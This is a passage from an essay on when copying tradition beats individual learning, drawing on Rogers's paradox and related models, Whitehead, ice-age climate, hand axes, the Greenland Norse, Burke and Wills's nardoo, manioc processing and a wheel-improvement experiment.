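The last row is like the town whose bus driver tosses a coin to decide whether to leave late. If the whole future were that random, neither routines nor individual learning would prepare anyone for it.

McElreath and colleagues also consider a world in which each place has its own right behaviour, which never changes, and people migrate between places. Newcomers bring behaviour that is wrong for their new home, and children may copy it. If few people migrate and learning alone takes a lot of effort, though not too much, copying the majority can replace individual learning entirely. Most people in each place already behave correctly, so children who copy the majority avoid the newcomers' mistakes. McElreath and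 colleagues think these conditions are rare. In their model of change over time, individual learning always survives, because somebody has to discover the right behaviour after each change.

McElreath and colleagues also show that when the environment changes over time, a family whose members sometimes copy and sometimes learn individually does better in the long run than one that always does either. In a family of pure copiers, all the members fail together whenever the environment changes, and these bad generations reduce long-run growth more than a simple average suggests. For example, a family that doubles in good generations and halves in bad ones grows by 25% on average, but after one of each it is back where it started, and a family that grows by a steady 10% overtakes it. Mixing copying with individual learning reduces this risk, much as an investor reduces hers by spreading her money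 over several companies.

### The social learning strategies tournament

Rogers's farmers can learn in only two ways. To explore many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues held a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize, described in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). Contestants submitted 104 strategies, each a set of rules for simulated individuals to follow.

The individuals lived in a world with 100 possible behaviours, of which a few paid very well and most paid little. In each round, an individual could do one of three things:

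- innovate, which meant learning a new behaviour and how much it paid
- observe, which meant learning what another individual was doing and roughly how much it paid
- exploit, which meant performing a behaviour it already knew and collecting the payoff.

Individuals earned payoffs only by exploiting, so they earned nothing in a round spent learning by either method. The payoffs changed from time to time, often within an individual's life. Individuals died at random, after fifty rounds on average, and those who had earned more were more likely to produce the replacements. A strategy succeeded if its followers came to make up most of the population.

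The winning strategy, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing, though many researchers had expected the best strategies to mix observing and innovating. Strategies that relied heavily on observing did well even though it took no less time than innovating and was less accurate.

Observation worked because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so an observer saw something that another individual had already chosen over alternatives. An innovator got a random behaviour, which was probably poor. If a behaviour's payoff collapsed, individuals who relied on it could switch to another, so observers tended to stop seeing bad behaviours. Rogers's copiers, by contrast, keep whatever they inherit. New behaviours still entered the population, partly because observers sometimes made mistakes and learned something that nobody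 was doing.

*Discountmachine* copied very selectively. It gave older information less weight and adjusted for how fast the environment seemed to be changing. It spent most of its time using behaviours it already knew, and estimated when learning again was likely to gain more than the payoff it would miss in the meantime. Successful strategies generally did most of their learning when the environment was changing. A person who behaved like this would rarely invent anything but would regularly check whether her knowledge was out of date, and few people would call that following a routine.

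The tournament made copying easier than it often is in life. Observers learned roughly how rewarding a behaviour was, and anyone could perform it after seeing it once. A farmer, by contrast, may see that her neighbour is prosperous without knowing whether the reason is his seed, his soil or family money. The result also depends on somebody discovering good behaviours first, so it does not show that a population could manage by copying alone.

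### When there is too much to try

People can be uncertain about other things besides when their environment will change. In *The Form of Uncertainty Affects Selection for Social Learning*, Turner, Moya and colleagues (2023) simulated individuals who all learned by trial and error but could also start from what older and more successful individuals had found. They varied how often the environment changed, how many behaviours were available, how clearly the payoffs differed, and how long the individuals had to learn.

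These kinds of uncertainty had different effects. Frequent change made copying less common, as in Rogers's model, but a larger number of possible behaviours made it more common, even when the environment changed often. A farmer choosing between two crops can easily try both. If there are a hundred, she might die before trying them all, and an old tip at least gives her somewhere to start. If the tip turns out to be wrong, she can abandon it, provided she is good enough at learning for herself.

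Copying others can therefore be better than working things out afresh, even in an unpredictable situation. Someone who moves to a strange city faces a lot of uncertainty, but most of it comes from the number of things she could do. Residents already know which of them work, so she should copy a lot. Villagers who encounter a disease unlike any they have known face at least as much uncertainty, but nobody there knows a response worth copying.

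The same person may also do well to copy some things and work out others. Rogers suggests that hunting techniques are hard to discover alone and slow to become obsolete, which favours copying. The best animal to pursue may depend on what is nearby that week, which favours working it out afresh. He cites a study of Aché foragers in eastern Paraguay, whose food choices fitted a simple model of the best diet that ignored tradition. Rogers would expect this fit if each forager worked out individually what to eat, though it does not prove that they did.

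### Individual learning is not general intelligence

An individual learner in these models is anyone who gets information directly from the environment. This sometimes takes very little intelligence. Rogers notes that rats are very good at it, since they sample unfamiliar foods and avoid those that make them ill. The models treat a farmer who reasons from the colour of the soil the same as one who plants seeds at random until something grows, if both reach the same result using the same time and resources.

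In these models, greater general ability could mean that individual learning uses up less of the harvest. Suppose that in the 500-year case all the farmers became better at reasoning, so that finding the right crop used up 1 sack instead of 2. The share of individual learners would rise from 21% to 47%. The average harvest would rise from 8 sacks to 9, an increase that copying does not produce in Rogers's model. Copiers would gain as much as individual learners, because they would have better-informed people to copy.

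But ability can also improve copying. Among critical learners, halving the loss from experimenting adds only about 0.05 sacks to the average, because they seldom experiment. Noticing every failure instead of half of them adds almost half a sack. In this example, the farmers would gain much more from being disposed to check whether the old crop still works than from being better able to find a new one. The relative gains would change if changes were more frequent or experiments led to larger losses.

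*Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (2020) models intelligence separately from how often people use it. In its simulations, the method of learning made little difference on easy tasks. On hard tasks, populations did best when their members were highly intelligent but rarely invented anything and mostly combined existing solutions. A low rate of invention is therefore poor evidence that a society has little use for intelligence.

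Real people also do not divide into copiers and individual learners. *Rogers’ paradox*, a guide to simulating these models, calls fixed types of learner unrealistic, because most organisms that can learn individually can also learn socially and probably use the same mechanisms for both. McElreath and Henrich agree that people always make inferences when others influence them. They keep the two types to make the model easier to follow, and say that an equivalent version exists in which every individual does some of each. In that version, 21% would be the share of each person's learning that is individual, so everyone would need some ability to find things out.

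The models also mostly concern behaviour whose value does not depend on what other people do, such as planting a crop that grows equally well whether or not the neighbours plant it. But a driver who worked out afresh which side of the road was best would be in trouble if everyone else drove on the other side, however good her reasoning. For conventions like this, copying the majority is right almost by definition, and an outsider who wants to fit in has little to gain from individual learning beyond finding out what the majority does.

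Historians and scientists would have to estimate the rate of environmental change, because none of the models supplies it. Rogers calculated how slow change would have to be for nine-tenths of a population to be copiers while behaviour still closely tracked the environment (a correlation of 0.9). The two environments in his model would have to alternate only once every 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years.

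## Was any society ever stable enough to live by routine?

Nearly 4,700 years between changes is a demanding standard, but some thinkers have believed the past came close to it. According to Whitehead, in *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), Western thinkers on society, politics, economics and education assumed, from Plato to the end of the nineteenth century, that each generation would live in much the same conditions as its parents and pass those conditions on to its children. He called his own time "the first period of human history for which this assumption is false".

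Whitehead made this claim in a chapter on foresight that began as a lecture at the Harvard Business School. Much of the chapter defends routine. He imagined a car company where everyone from the miner to the president is trained exactly for one job, and nobody needs to understand the whole. Insect societies have run this way for perhaps millions of years. He argued that human society also depends on routine, and that civilisation would vanish without it.

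But routines have limits, and someone has to notice when they no longer fit. Whitehead thought that nobody could foresee exactly what business people would need to know, so they would also need "an unspecialized aptitude" for drawing general conclusions from particular cases and recognising the same principle in different circumstances. This is the argument from an unpredictable future, but Whitehead kept routine as the larger part of the preparation. He added that people who understand present conditions can sometimes see a change coming. For example, he warned that the slow pace of change in farming might not last. Iowa farmers had just begun to plant hybrid corn at the time.

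### How often did conditions change?

Whitehead used rough estimates to argue that earlier thinkers had been right to assume a stable society. Before modern science, he thought, a gradual change of climate took about 5,000 years, a people took about 500 years to outgrow its territory and move into new lands, and major inventions came at least 500 years apart. Since these periods are much longer than a human life, he concluded that people had been able to adapt to fixed conditions.

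The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a change that comes once in 500 years still comes in somebody's lifetime. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a person who lives for sixty years has about an 11% chance of meeting at least one.

| Average time between changes | Chance of meeting one in sixty years |
|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 1% |
| 500 years | 11% |
| 100 years | 45% |
| 25 years | 91% |

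People also rely on many routines at once. Suppose a villager depends on ten, for things like sowing, storing food, treating illness and trading with the next valley, and each becomes obsolete once in 500 years, independently of the others. Most of what her parents taught her will still work, but she has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one of these routines fail in her lifetime.

Whitehead probably also underestimated how much had changed. He saw practically no advance in technology between the Roman Empire in AD 100 and the end of the Middle Ages, apart from some metalwork, clockwork, gunpowder and navigation. This leaves out windmills, spectacles and the spread of paper-making. He acknowledged plagues, floods and invasions, but treated them as interruptions, after which those who escaped returned to familiar conditions. The Black Death doesn't fit this description. It killed at least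 a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Labour then became so scarce that English farm workers could demand much higher wages, although Parliament passed laws to stop them, and landlords had to relearn how to hire reapers, which their fathers had taught them.

Whitehead's claim is easier to defend if he meant only that the pace of change has increased. Printing moved from metal type to computers within one printer's career, and the same printer could expect other changes before he died.

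### Ice ages and the calm that followed

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but the present warm period, the Holocene, began only about 11,700 years ago. The climate before then was much less steady. Snow from the last glacial period, which began about 115,000 years ago, survives in Greenland as layers of ice whose oxygen composition varies with the temperature when the snow fell. From these layers, climate scientists have identified about 25 occasions when Greenland warmed by roughly 5 to 16 degrees Celsius, usually within decades, and then cooled again over centuries or longer.

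Nobody lived in Greenland then, but the changes extended well beyond it. Mud from Lago Grande di Monticchio, a lake in southern Italy, contains pollen from the plants that grew around it. In *Rapid environmental changes in southern Europe during the last glacial period* (1999), Allen and colleagues report that the vegetation there often changed in less than 200 years, and that many of the changes matched those in Greenland.

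Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that nobody could have farmed during the Pleistocene because the climate was dry, the air contained less of the carbon dioxide that plants need, and the weather varied greatly over short periods. A farming family needs roughly the same crops to succeed year after year. Archaeologists know of no society that came to depend heavily on plants before the Holocene, but several did so independently once it began. A calm climate may have been necessary for farming, but it was not enough, since some regions took thousands of years longer than others to start.

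In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, Matranga (2024) attributes the invention of farming to seasonality, the difference in conditions between parts of the year. Such change need not defeat a routine. If food runs short every winter, a family can prepare by storing some every autumn, as their grandparents did.

The ice cores could also lead us to overestimate how much change any one person had to cope with. Twenty-five great warmings in about 100,000 years is one every 4,000 years, so the large majority of people lived and died between them. The smaller, more frequent variations that Richerson and colleagues emphasise were more likely to upset somebody's routines. Even in the Holocene, the Sahara turned from grassland with lakes into desert, and its herders had to move or find another way to live.

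### Did a changing climate make people adaptable?

The palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts thinks that unstable conditions shaped the human species. In an interview with Climate.gov, *Climate and human evolution* (2016), he described variability selection, a form of natural selection that explains adaptations as responses to a dramatic increase in environmental variability. If a region alternates between lakes and dust, an animal that depends on lakes dies out when they dry up, while one that can live in either setting survives. Over many such swings, selection should favour versatility. If Potts is right, change itself recurred often enough for evolution to act on it, which would help explain why people can solve problems that their ancestors never met.

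Evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from matching dates. Potts and Faith (2015) studied alternating periods of high and low climate variability. According to Popular Archaeology's *Prehistoric climate variability a key factor in human evolution, say scientists*, their model predicts eight long periods of instability in East Africa, which correlate with innovations in human evolution. But long periods are easy to match by chance, since if they covered half of the time, half of all innovations would be expected to fall within them anyway.

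The length of the swings is another difficulty. A dry phase of 10,000 years lasts about 400 generations, which is plenty of time for selection to adapt a population to drought. The population may then lose any versatility that takes energy to maintain, unless conditions also vary within the phase or the energy needed is small.

In *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, Richerson and Boyd are sympathetic to the idea that fluctuating climates influenced human evolution, but they object that the link was not well specified. They stress culture, which can change faster than genes. On their view, an unstable climate might have made people better at learning from one another as well as at reasoning alone.

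In a more direct test, Andrew Cohen, a geoscientist at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues compared records of Africa's past environment with the rates at which species appeared and died out. They concluded that the two may not be closely related, according to Colorado State University's *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought*. This counts against the idea that variability regularly produces new species. It is weaker evidence about human adaptability, because a species can become more versatile without splitting in two or dying out. For now, variability selection is a reasonable hypothesis about why people can cope with change, but past climate instability is much better established than its effect on human minds.

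### A tool that lasted a million years

If past conditions were so unstable, it is surprising that hand axes changed so little. A hand axe is a stone, usually teardrop-shaped or oval, with flakes struck off both sides to leave a sharp edge. Archaeologists call the tradition Acheulean. Its oldest known examples, from Kenya, are about 1.76 million years old, and people in some places were still making hand axes less than 200,000 years ago. At 25 years per generation, the tradition lasted about 60,000 generations.

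One explanation is that the conditions that made hand axes useful did not change, even as the lakes filled and dried up. Hand axes are good for cutting up carcasses, and an antelope's joints are much the same in a wet century as in a dry one.

Research in southern Kenya gives this explanation some support. Potts, Dommain and colleagues (2020), in *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, drilled a sediment core near a site where smaller and more varied tools had replaced hand axes between about 500,000 and 300,000 years ago. The supply of water and plants had been relatively stable, but it began to fluctuate more and more from about 400,000 years ago. The dates fit the idea that people changed their tools when their resources became less reliable. However, the study covers only one transition in one region, and the tools could have changed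 long before the fluctuations began.

The makers may also have lacked the ability to invent much else. Corbey and colleagues propose in *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) that genes partly controlled how the makers produced hand axes, much as genes partly control the songs of some birds. If so, the hand axe's persistence would not show that tradition served people well, because the tool would not have been purely a tradition. But modern volunteers need many hours of practice to make a good hand axe, so genes could hardly have been enough on their own.

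Finally, most of what these people made has rotted away. Wood survives only in unusual conditions, such as the waterlogged ground that preserved spears at Clacton in England and Schöningen in Germany. An archaeologist who found only kitchen knives from the last 500 years might conclude that cooking had hardly changed. Archaeologists also group tools by general shape, which can hide change, since many later hand axes are thinner and more regular than early ones.

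These explanations are compatible, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes. The hand axe is therefore good evidence that a single routine can last for a very long time, but not that its users lived by routine in everything else.

### The Greenland Norse

Written records and well-preserved bones give a fuller picture of the Norse in Greenland, a much more recent society. Farmers from Iceland settled in the south-west around 985 with cattle, sheep and goats. They built churches and traded walrus ivory for European goods. They had abandoned the smaller of their two settlements by about 1400, and the larger one by the later fifteenth century. The last written record of them describes a wedding in 1408.

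Many writers once treated the Norse as a warning against clinging to routine. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond argued that the Norse held on to European values and cattle farming as the climate cooled, and refused to learn from the Inuit, who lived successfully in the same region. There is some evidence for this, since archaeologists have found hardly any sign that the Norse took up Inuit harpoons or learned to hunt ringed seals through the winter ice.

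Their diet changed a good deal, however. Seafood contains more carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon, than most food from the land in Greenland. Bone takes up carbon from what a person eats, so researchers can use it to estimate how much of someone's food came from the sea. Arneborg and colleagues did this for 27 skeletons in *Change of diet of the Greenland Vikings* (1999) and estimated that the share rose from about 20% in the early settlement to about 80% near its end. Animal bones from Norse farms suggest that much of the seafood was seal.

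This rules out the simplest version of the older account, in which the Norse starved beside a sea full of food, but it doesn't show that they reasoned their way to a new diet. About 18 generations separate the first settlers from the last, so the share of seafood rose by an average of a little over 3 percentage points per generation. If children ate slightly more seal than their parents had whenever the hay was poor, the whole change could have happened without anyone planning it. A sample of 27 also can't establish whether the change was that gradual or came in a few bad decades when people had to make deliberate decisions.

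Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues argue in *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities, and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* (2012) that the Norse adapted well by becoming more specialised, and that this later made them vulnerable to a different problem. They had come to depend on hunting migrating seals together, which required many people and boats at the right time. A small, isolated colony could not easily replace those people, and changes in European trade reduced its opportunities.

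It is hard to know whether greater general ability would have saved the Greenland Norse. They might have noticed sooner that the Inuit method of hunting worked better, but leaving might still have been their best option, and perhaps most of them did leave. In any case, a community that valued its customs highly faced a cooler climate, new neighbours and a changing market within about 450 years.

### Do people from changeable climates value tradition less?

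In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, the economists Giuliano and Nunn (2021) used data from around the world to test whether societies in general rely more on tradition where conditions are stable, which single cases like the Norse cannot establish. They started from a version of Rogers's model, which predicts this pattern.

To measure change, they used past temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice, coral and sediment. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy twenty-year generations. For each part of the world, they averaged the temperature in each generation and calculated how much the seventy averages varied. They then matched these figures to the traditional homelands of nearly 1,300 ethnic groups, and used a map of languages to estimate how much change the ancestors of each country's present population had lived through.

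Giuliano and Nunn measured tradition using the World Values Survey, a survey of people's beliefs in many countries. Respondents said how much they resembled a person to whom tradition and the customs of family or religion are important, and Giuliano and Nunn scored the answers from 1 to 6.

People whose ancestors had more changeable climates valued tradition less. Among 74 countries, one standard deviation more climate variability went with a tradition score 0.20 points lower, which is 36% of a standard deviation in the countries' averages. This estimate allows for national income, distance from the equator and some features of the ancestral societies. Giuliano and Nunn also compared about 112,000 people with members of other ethnic groups in their own country. In that comparison, one standard deviation more variability went with a score 0.076 points lower, or about 5% of a standard deviation.

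The gap between 36% and 5% looks larger than it is, because individuals differ from one another far more than national averages do. Measured against the differences between individuals, the first figure would be about 14%. That is still more than twice the second, which suggests that part of the pattern between countries comes from other things that neighbouring countries share. The comparison within countries is therefore more convincing, and it shows a very small effect.

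The country results were similar when Giuliano and Nunn left out the Americas, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, where many people descend from recent immigrants. They also tested whether customs lasted longer where climates had been steadier. The share of women in paid work in 1970 predicted the share in 2012 well in the country with the steadiest ancestral climate, but not at all in the country with the most changeable one. Among children of immigrants to the United States, those with ancestors from changeable climates were less likely to marry within their group or to speak its language at home. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada whose ancestral lands had more changeable climates were also less likely to speak their traditional languages.

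Other economists have challenged some of these last results. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the article's descriptions of its methods with the computer code and reported 26 mistakes. The available data allowed them to correct 14, after which 9 of the 17 main estimates they re-examined were no longer distinguishable from zero. For example, one estimate for people living with their parents went from −0.767 to −0.427. The journal *Economic Inquiry* published the replication in January 2026.

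Giuliano and Nunn (2024) reply in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* that their tables are correct and that most of the supposed mistakes are reasonable choices about whom to include. They admit that some wording was imprecise and that about 1,000 couples in the marriage study were living together rather than married. They report that the results for indigenous people in the United States weaken considerably in some tests when they leave out everyone in rural areas. This is a poor test because it removes so many people; in one comparison, the number of ethnic groups drops from 77 to 22.

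An estimate that loses statistical significance in a smaller sample may still reflect a real effect, so the replication does not refute the hypothesis, but it does weaken the evidence about languages. It does not affect the comparison of countries, since Bertoli and colleagues examined only the analyses of individuals. They also point out that the survey records the language people speak at home. A grandchild of immigrants who has given up the family's language therefore counts as part of the majority, although the hypothesis is about people like her.

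Even if all the original estimates are right, they do not show that any society was stable enough to live by routine. The estimate for countries implies a difference of only about 0.8 points on the six-point scale between countries with the steadiest ancestral climates and those with the most changeable. Valuing family customs is also different from following routines in practical matters. A farmer may keep all her grandmother's religious holidays and still try a new variety of wheat each year.

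### Stable conditions and repeated situations

A society's general conditions can stay the same while no two days in it are alike. Antelope may keep the same habits for thousands of years, and a hunter can learn those habits from his elders. But they cannot teach him where a particular antelope went this morning, because it had not gone there yet when they taught him.

Louis Liebenberg, who spent years tracking animals with hunters in the Kalahari, describes how they deal with this in *The Art of Tracking* (1990). In soft, open ground, a tracker may be able to follow one clear footprint after another. Where the signs are fainter, he gathers scattered evidence and works out what the animal was doing. On the hardest ground, he forms a hypothesis about where the animal was going, then goes to look for tracks where they should be if he is right.

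Suppose the tracks of a kudu, a large antelope, disappear on hard ground late in the morning. The tracker knows that kudu rest in shade when it is hot, and that the nearest thick bushes are to the north. He goes straight there, which saves a long search. If he finds fresh tracks, his guess was probably right. If he finds none, he has to ask whether the animal smelled the hunters, whether it was injured, or whether he misread its direction earlier. This closely resembles the search and inference that Baron describes, including the need to give up a favoured idea.

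Blurton Jones and Konner noticed the same care with evidence when they discussed animal behaviour with !Kung hunters. They found that the hunters distinguished what they had seen themselves from what they had inferred or heard from others (*!Kung knowledge of animal behavior*, 1976).

Liebenberg also suggests that tracking was the origin of science, which is much harder to establish because twentieth-century hunters are not a sample of Pleistocene people. Tracking may also be a narrower skill than it seems. A hunter who tests his guesses about kudu may not test his guesses about illness, and without his knowledge of the animals he would have few good guesses to test. Even if the skill is narrow, the example shows that people with a long tradition and detailed inherited knowledge still had to reason, often several times in a single hunt.

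Farmers and toolmakers face milder versions of the same problem. A family may have sown barley in the same field for ten generations, but someone still has to decide whether this week's warm weather will last. Every stone has different flaws, so a person making a hand axe cannot repeat the blows that worked on the last stone.

### How much routine would stability justify?

The answer differs from one part of life to another. In much of Latin America, cooks traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash. As Giuliano and Nunn explain, this helps the body absorb the vitamin niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. The routine worked even though the cooks did not know this. The chemistry of maize does not change with the weather, and a curious cook who left out the ash would probably notice nothing wrong for months. In such cases it is better to keep to the routine, even in a society where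 much else is changing.

Whitehead likewise advised modern business people to learn how long different habits last. He thought a fashion in dress might last three months or three years, and a widespread religious movement about a hundred years. People can therefore rely on inherited routines for some things and check others often, and "stable" describes a particular activity better than it describes a whole society.

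Someone still has to judge which activities can be left to routine. Maize reached southern Europe from the Americas without the custom of boiling it with ash, and poor families there who ate little else developed pellagra. The plant and the human body were the same, but the new growers had learned only part of the routine, and none of them knew that anything was missing.

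## How far does reasoning get people who lack local knowledge?

In June 1861 two explorers were dying beside Cooper Creek, in the interior of Australia, although the local people had enough food to give some away. Like the maize growers of southern Europe, the explorers were eating a plant without knowing the full routine for preparing it. Cases like theirs are the best evidence that general intelligence often doesn't prepare people for the unknown.

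### Burke and Wills

The Royal Society of Victoria sent an expedition from Melbourne in August 1860 to cross the continent from south to north. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, was a police superintendent with no experience of exploring. William John Wills, who became his deputy, was a surveyor who had also studied medicine. The party took camels, wagons and many tonnes of supplies, but knew very little about finding food in the interior.

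In December, Burke left some of his men at a depot on Cooper Creek and set off for the north coast with Wills, John King and Charles Gray. They reached tidal water in February, but Gray died on the way back. The other three arrived at the depot on the evening of 21 April and found that the men waiting for them had left that morning.

They dug up the food the men had buried for them beside a tree and set out for a settlement near Mount Hopeless, in South Australia, but turned back because they could not find enough water. Meanwhile, two of the expedition's men had returned to the tree and left again. According to Burke & Wills Web, an online archive of the expedition's records, neither party changed the markings on the tree, so each concluded that the other had not been there.

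By then the three explorers depended on the Yandruwandha, who lived along that part of the creek and gave them fish and nardoo cakes. The Yandruwandha made the cakes from the hard, seed-like spore cases of nardoo, a fern that looks like clover. A fire then destroyed the explorers' shelter and nearly everything they owned. When the Yandruwandha moved camp, the explorers gathered and pounded nardoo for themselves. They grew weaker even though they found plenty and, according to Wills's journal, were eating four or five pounds a day between them in June.

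Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine, or vitamin B1. Prolonged lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which damages the nerves and heart and weakens the legs. In a common reconstruction, the Yandruwandha ground the spore cases with plenty of water, while the explorers pounded theirs dry. Accounts differ on how much this mattered. The National Museum of Australia says the Yandruwandha's careful preparation removed the enzyme, and State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says the explorers missed the soaking step. But Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* says the enzyme was only partly neutralised and that the Yandruwandha also got vitamins from a very varied diet. If so, living on nardoo alone would have put the explorers in some danger even if they had prepared it properly.

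The cause of death is also uncertain. The Friends think that Burke and Wills probably died of beriberi, while the museum attributes their deaths to malnutrition worsened by beriberi. Wills described his arms and legs as nearly skin and bone, which fits ordinary starvation, but his growing weakness fits either explanation. A relief party did not reach the remains until September, too late to determine the cause.

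Wills tried to reason about what was happening to him. In his last entry he wrote that starving on nardoo was "by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness, and that it satisfied his appetite. He suspected that the food of the region lacked fat and sugar. This guess was sensible and may have been partly right, but it would not have led him to wash the flour. Scientists did not identify vitamins until the twentieth century. Wills had only a few weeks and his own failing body to experiment on, and the nardoo seemed adequate because it filled his stomach.

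However, he didn't need to understand thiamine if he could find out exactly what the Yandruwandha did and copy all of it, or stay near them and share their food. Burke made both difficult because, according to State Library Victoria, he disliked depending on people he considered inferior and rudely refused their gifts of food.

After Burke and Wills died, King went to look for the Yandruwandha, and they took him in. He later testified that they seemed to feel great compassion for him once they understood he was alone. By his own account, he shot birds for them and treated a woman's sore arm. King knew no more about vitamins than Wills did, and there is no reason to think he was cleverer. He survived until the relief party came because he stayed with people who knew how to live there.

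### Why manioc is hard to work out

Wills could have learned how to prepare nardoo by watching someone do it, but he would have struggled to discover the method himself. Manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that hundreds of millions of people eat, illustrates the difficulty. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when the root is crushed. Tukanoan women in the north-west Amazon traditionally scrape the roots, grate them, and wash the pulp to separate starch, fibre and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but let the solids stand for about two days before baking them.

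A cook who only boiled the roots would remove the bitter taste and save days of work, and nobody would be sick that evening. But enough cyanide may remain to harm her family over years, too slowly for anyone to see the cause, as with maize cooked without ash.

If the routine had five steps, and a cook could leave out any of them, there would be 32 versions. If each took five years to show its effect on health, one family trying them in turn might need 160 years. Thirty-two families, each using a different version, could have the evidence in five years, provided that they compared their health and could separate the effects of manioc from other causes of illness. Reasoning would also help, because someone who guessed that water carries the poison away could rule out the 16 versions that skip washing.

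Manioc's introduction to Africa provides a rough test. Portuguese traders took the crop there in the sixteenth century without the Amazonian routine for processing it. Many African communities developed effective methods of their own, such as soaking the roots for several days. So people can develop a working method without inheriting one. But konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently weakens the legs, still breaks out in some regions when drought or war leads hungry families to shorten the processing.

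### The cultural niche and the cognitive niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, conclude from such cases that intelligence alone cannot explain how humans came to live in so many habitats. They argue that people may be cleverer than other animals, but nobody is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. Instead, people learn from others, and the knowledge accumulates over generations until it exceeds what any individual could invent.

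They ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and then list some of what the Inuit there knew. The Inuit made winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They heated snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat through a wick of moss. To catch a seal, a hunter found a breathing hole in the ice, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, felt its shape with a piece of curved antler, and laid a bit of down over the opening. He then stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Working out only some of this would not be enough, since a newcomer who had reinvented the harpoon but not the boots would still freeze.

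Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice off King William Island in 1846. It had a large library, a hand-picked crew and food for three years, but every man died in an area where the Inuit had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Inuit to teach him to make skin clothes, hunt seals and handle dogs, and his crew survived both winters.

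The two expeditions differed in more than local knowledge. Franklin brought 129 men, while Amundsen had six companions. Boyd and colleagues call the region unproductive even by Arctic standards but describe the island as rich in animals, and it is unclear whether the island could have fed more than a hundred extra hunters, however skilled. Amundsen could also learn from Franklin's failure. Still, the Inuit certainly knew useful things that Franklin's men did not discover in two years of trying to survive.

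If people often don't understand why their useful routines work, it makes sense to copy even the steps that seem pointless. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some actions that obviously do nothing. Children copy every action, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and get the reward more efficiently. With nardoo or manioc, though, the children's habit would be safer. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish during pregnancy and while breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins in the fish. The women share these taboos but explain them in quite different ways.

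Boyd and colleagues accept that the same habit also spreads useless or harmful practices, as long as the harm is not obvious.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had given a different explanation of human success in 2010. He argued that people occupy a "cognitive niche", in which they overcome the defences of plants and animals by reasoning about cause and effect. They use mental models of the world to design traps, poisons and tools, and correct the designs when they fail. Pinker argued that this ability evolved together with language and cooperation, because each makes the others more valuable. People can explain how to build a fish trap without losing that knowledge, whereas giving away meat leaves them with less. Language makes such knowledge easy to share, and sharing it is worthwhile if other people return the favour.

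Pinker and Boyd and colleagues agree that people learn from one another. Pinker does not claim that a lone genius would have survived on King William Island, so the failure of isolated explorers counts against only the crudest version of his view. They disagree mainly about where good techniques come from. On Pinker's view, somebody usually worked out why a technique was better and passed on at least some of that understanding. Boyd and colleagues think that small improvements, lucky accidents and selective copying can account for most good techniques. An archer whose uncle's bow shoots farther might copy its thickness, taper and sinew plaiting. Even if only the plaiting matters, he still gets a better bow. Boyd and colleagues add that low-effort copying cannot by itself explain why populations adapted so well, because it loses its advantage as it spreads, as in Rogers's model.

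### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment on whether a technology can improve without its users understanding it better. Their wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight, and rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each weight could go in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to turn. A weight farther out on the top or leading spoke can give the wheel a better start but also makes it harder to turn, so the best setting is a compromise.

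The participants were 140 people recruited from universities in Lille, arranged in 28 chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the settings and speeds of the last two attempts to the next person. In half of the chains, people also passed on a short written theory of what made the wheel go faster. Everyone earned more money if their own wheels and the next person's did well.

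In chains without written theories, the first person's final wheel took about 29 seconds on average to cover a metre, and the fifth person's took about 25. The best possible time was about 23 seconds, so the chains achieved more than 70% of the possible improvement in speed.

To measure understanding, the researchers showed each participant ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 out of 10, and the last averaged 4.5. Guessing would give about 3.3, so participants understood something, but the later ones understood no more than the earlier ones.

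Written theories did not noticeably speed up the improvement. Of the 56 theories that people inherited, only 6 covered both of the principles that mattered, and 18 covered neither. People who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse. They had tried a narrower range of wheels, and so had less chance to notice what their partly correct theory left out.

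The experiment shows that a device can improve while its users' test scores stay the same. It doesn't show that the chains did better than one person would have done with all 25 attempts, because nobody was given that many. The wheel was also an easy case for learning by trial, because participants saw an exact speed after every attempt, feedback that Wills didn't have with nardoo.

### Objections to the task and the test

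Olivier Morin, a researcher on cultural evolution, praised the study but argued in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the participants had some understanding, even if it was imperfect. They avoided settings that made the wheel both slower to start and slower overall, rather than moving the weights at random, which narrowed the search before their first attempt.

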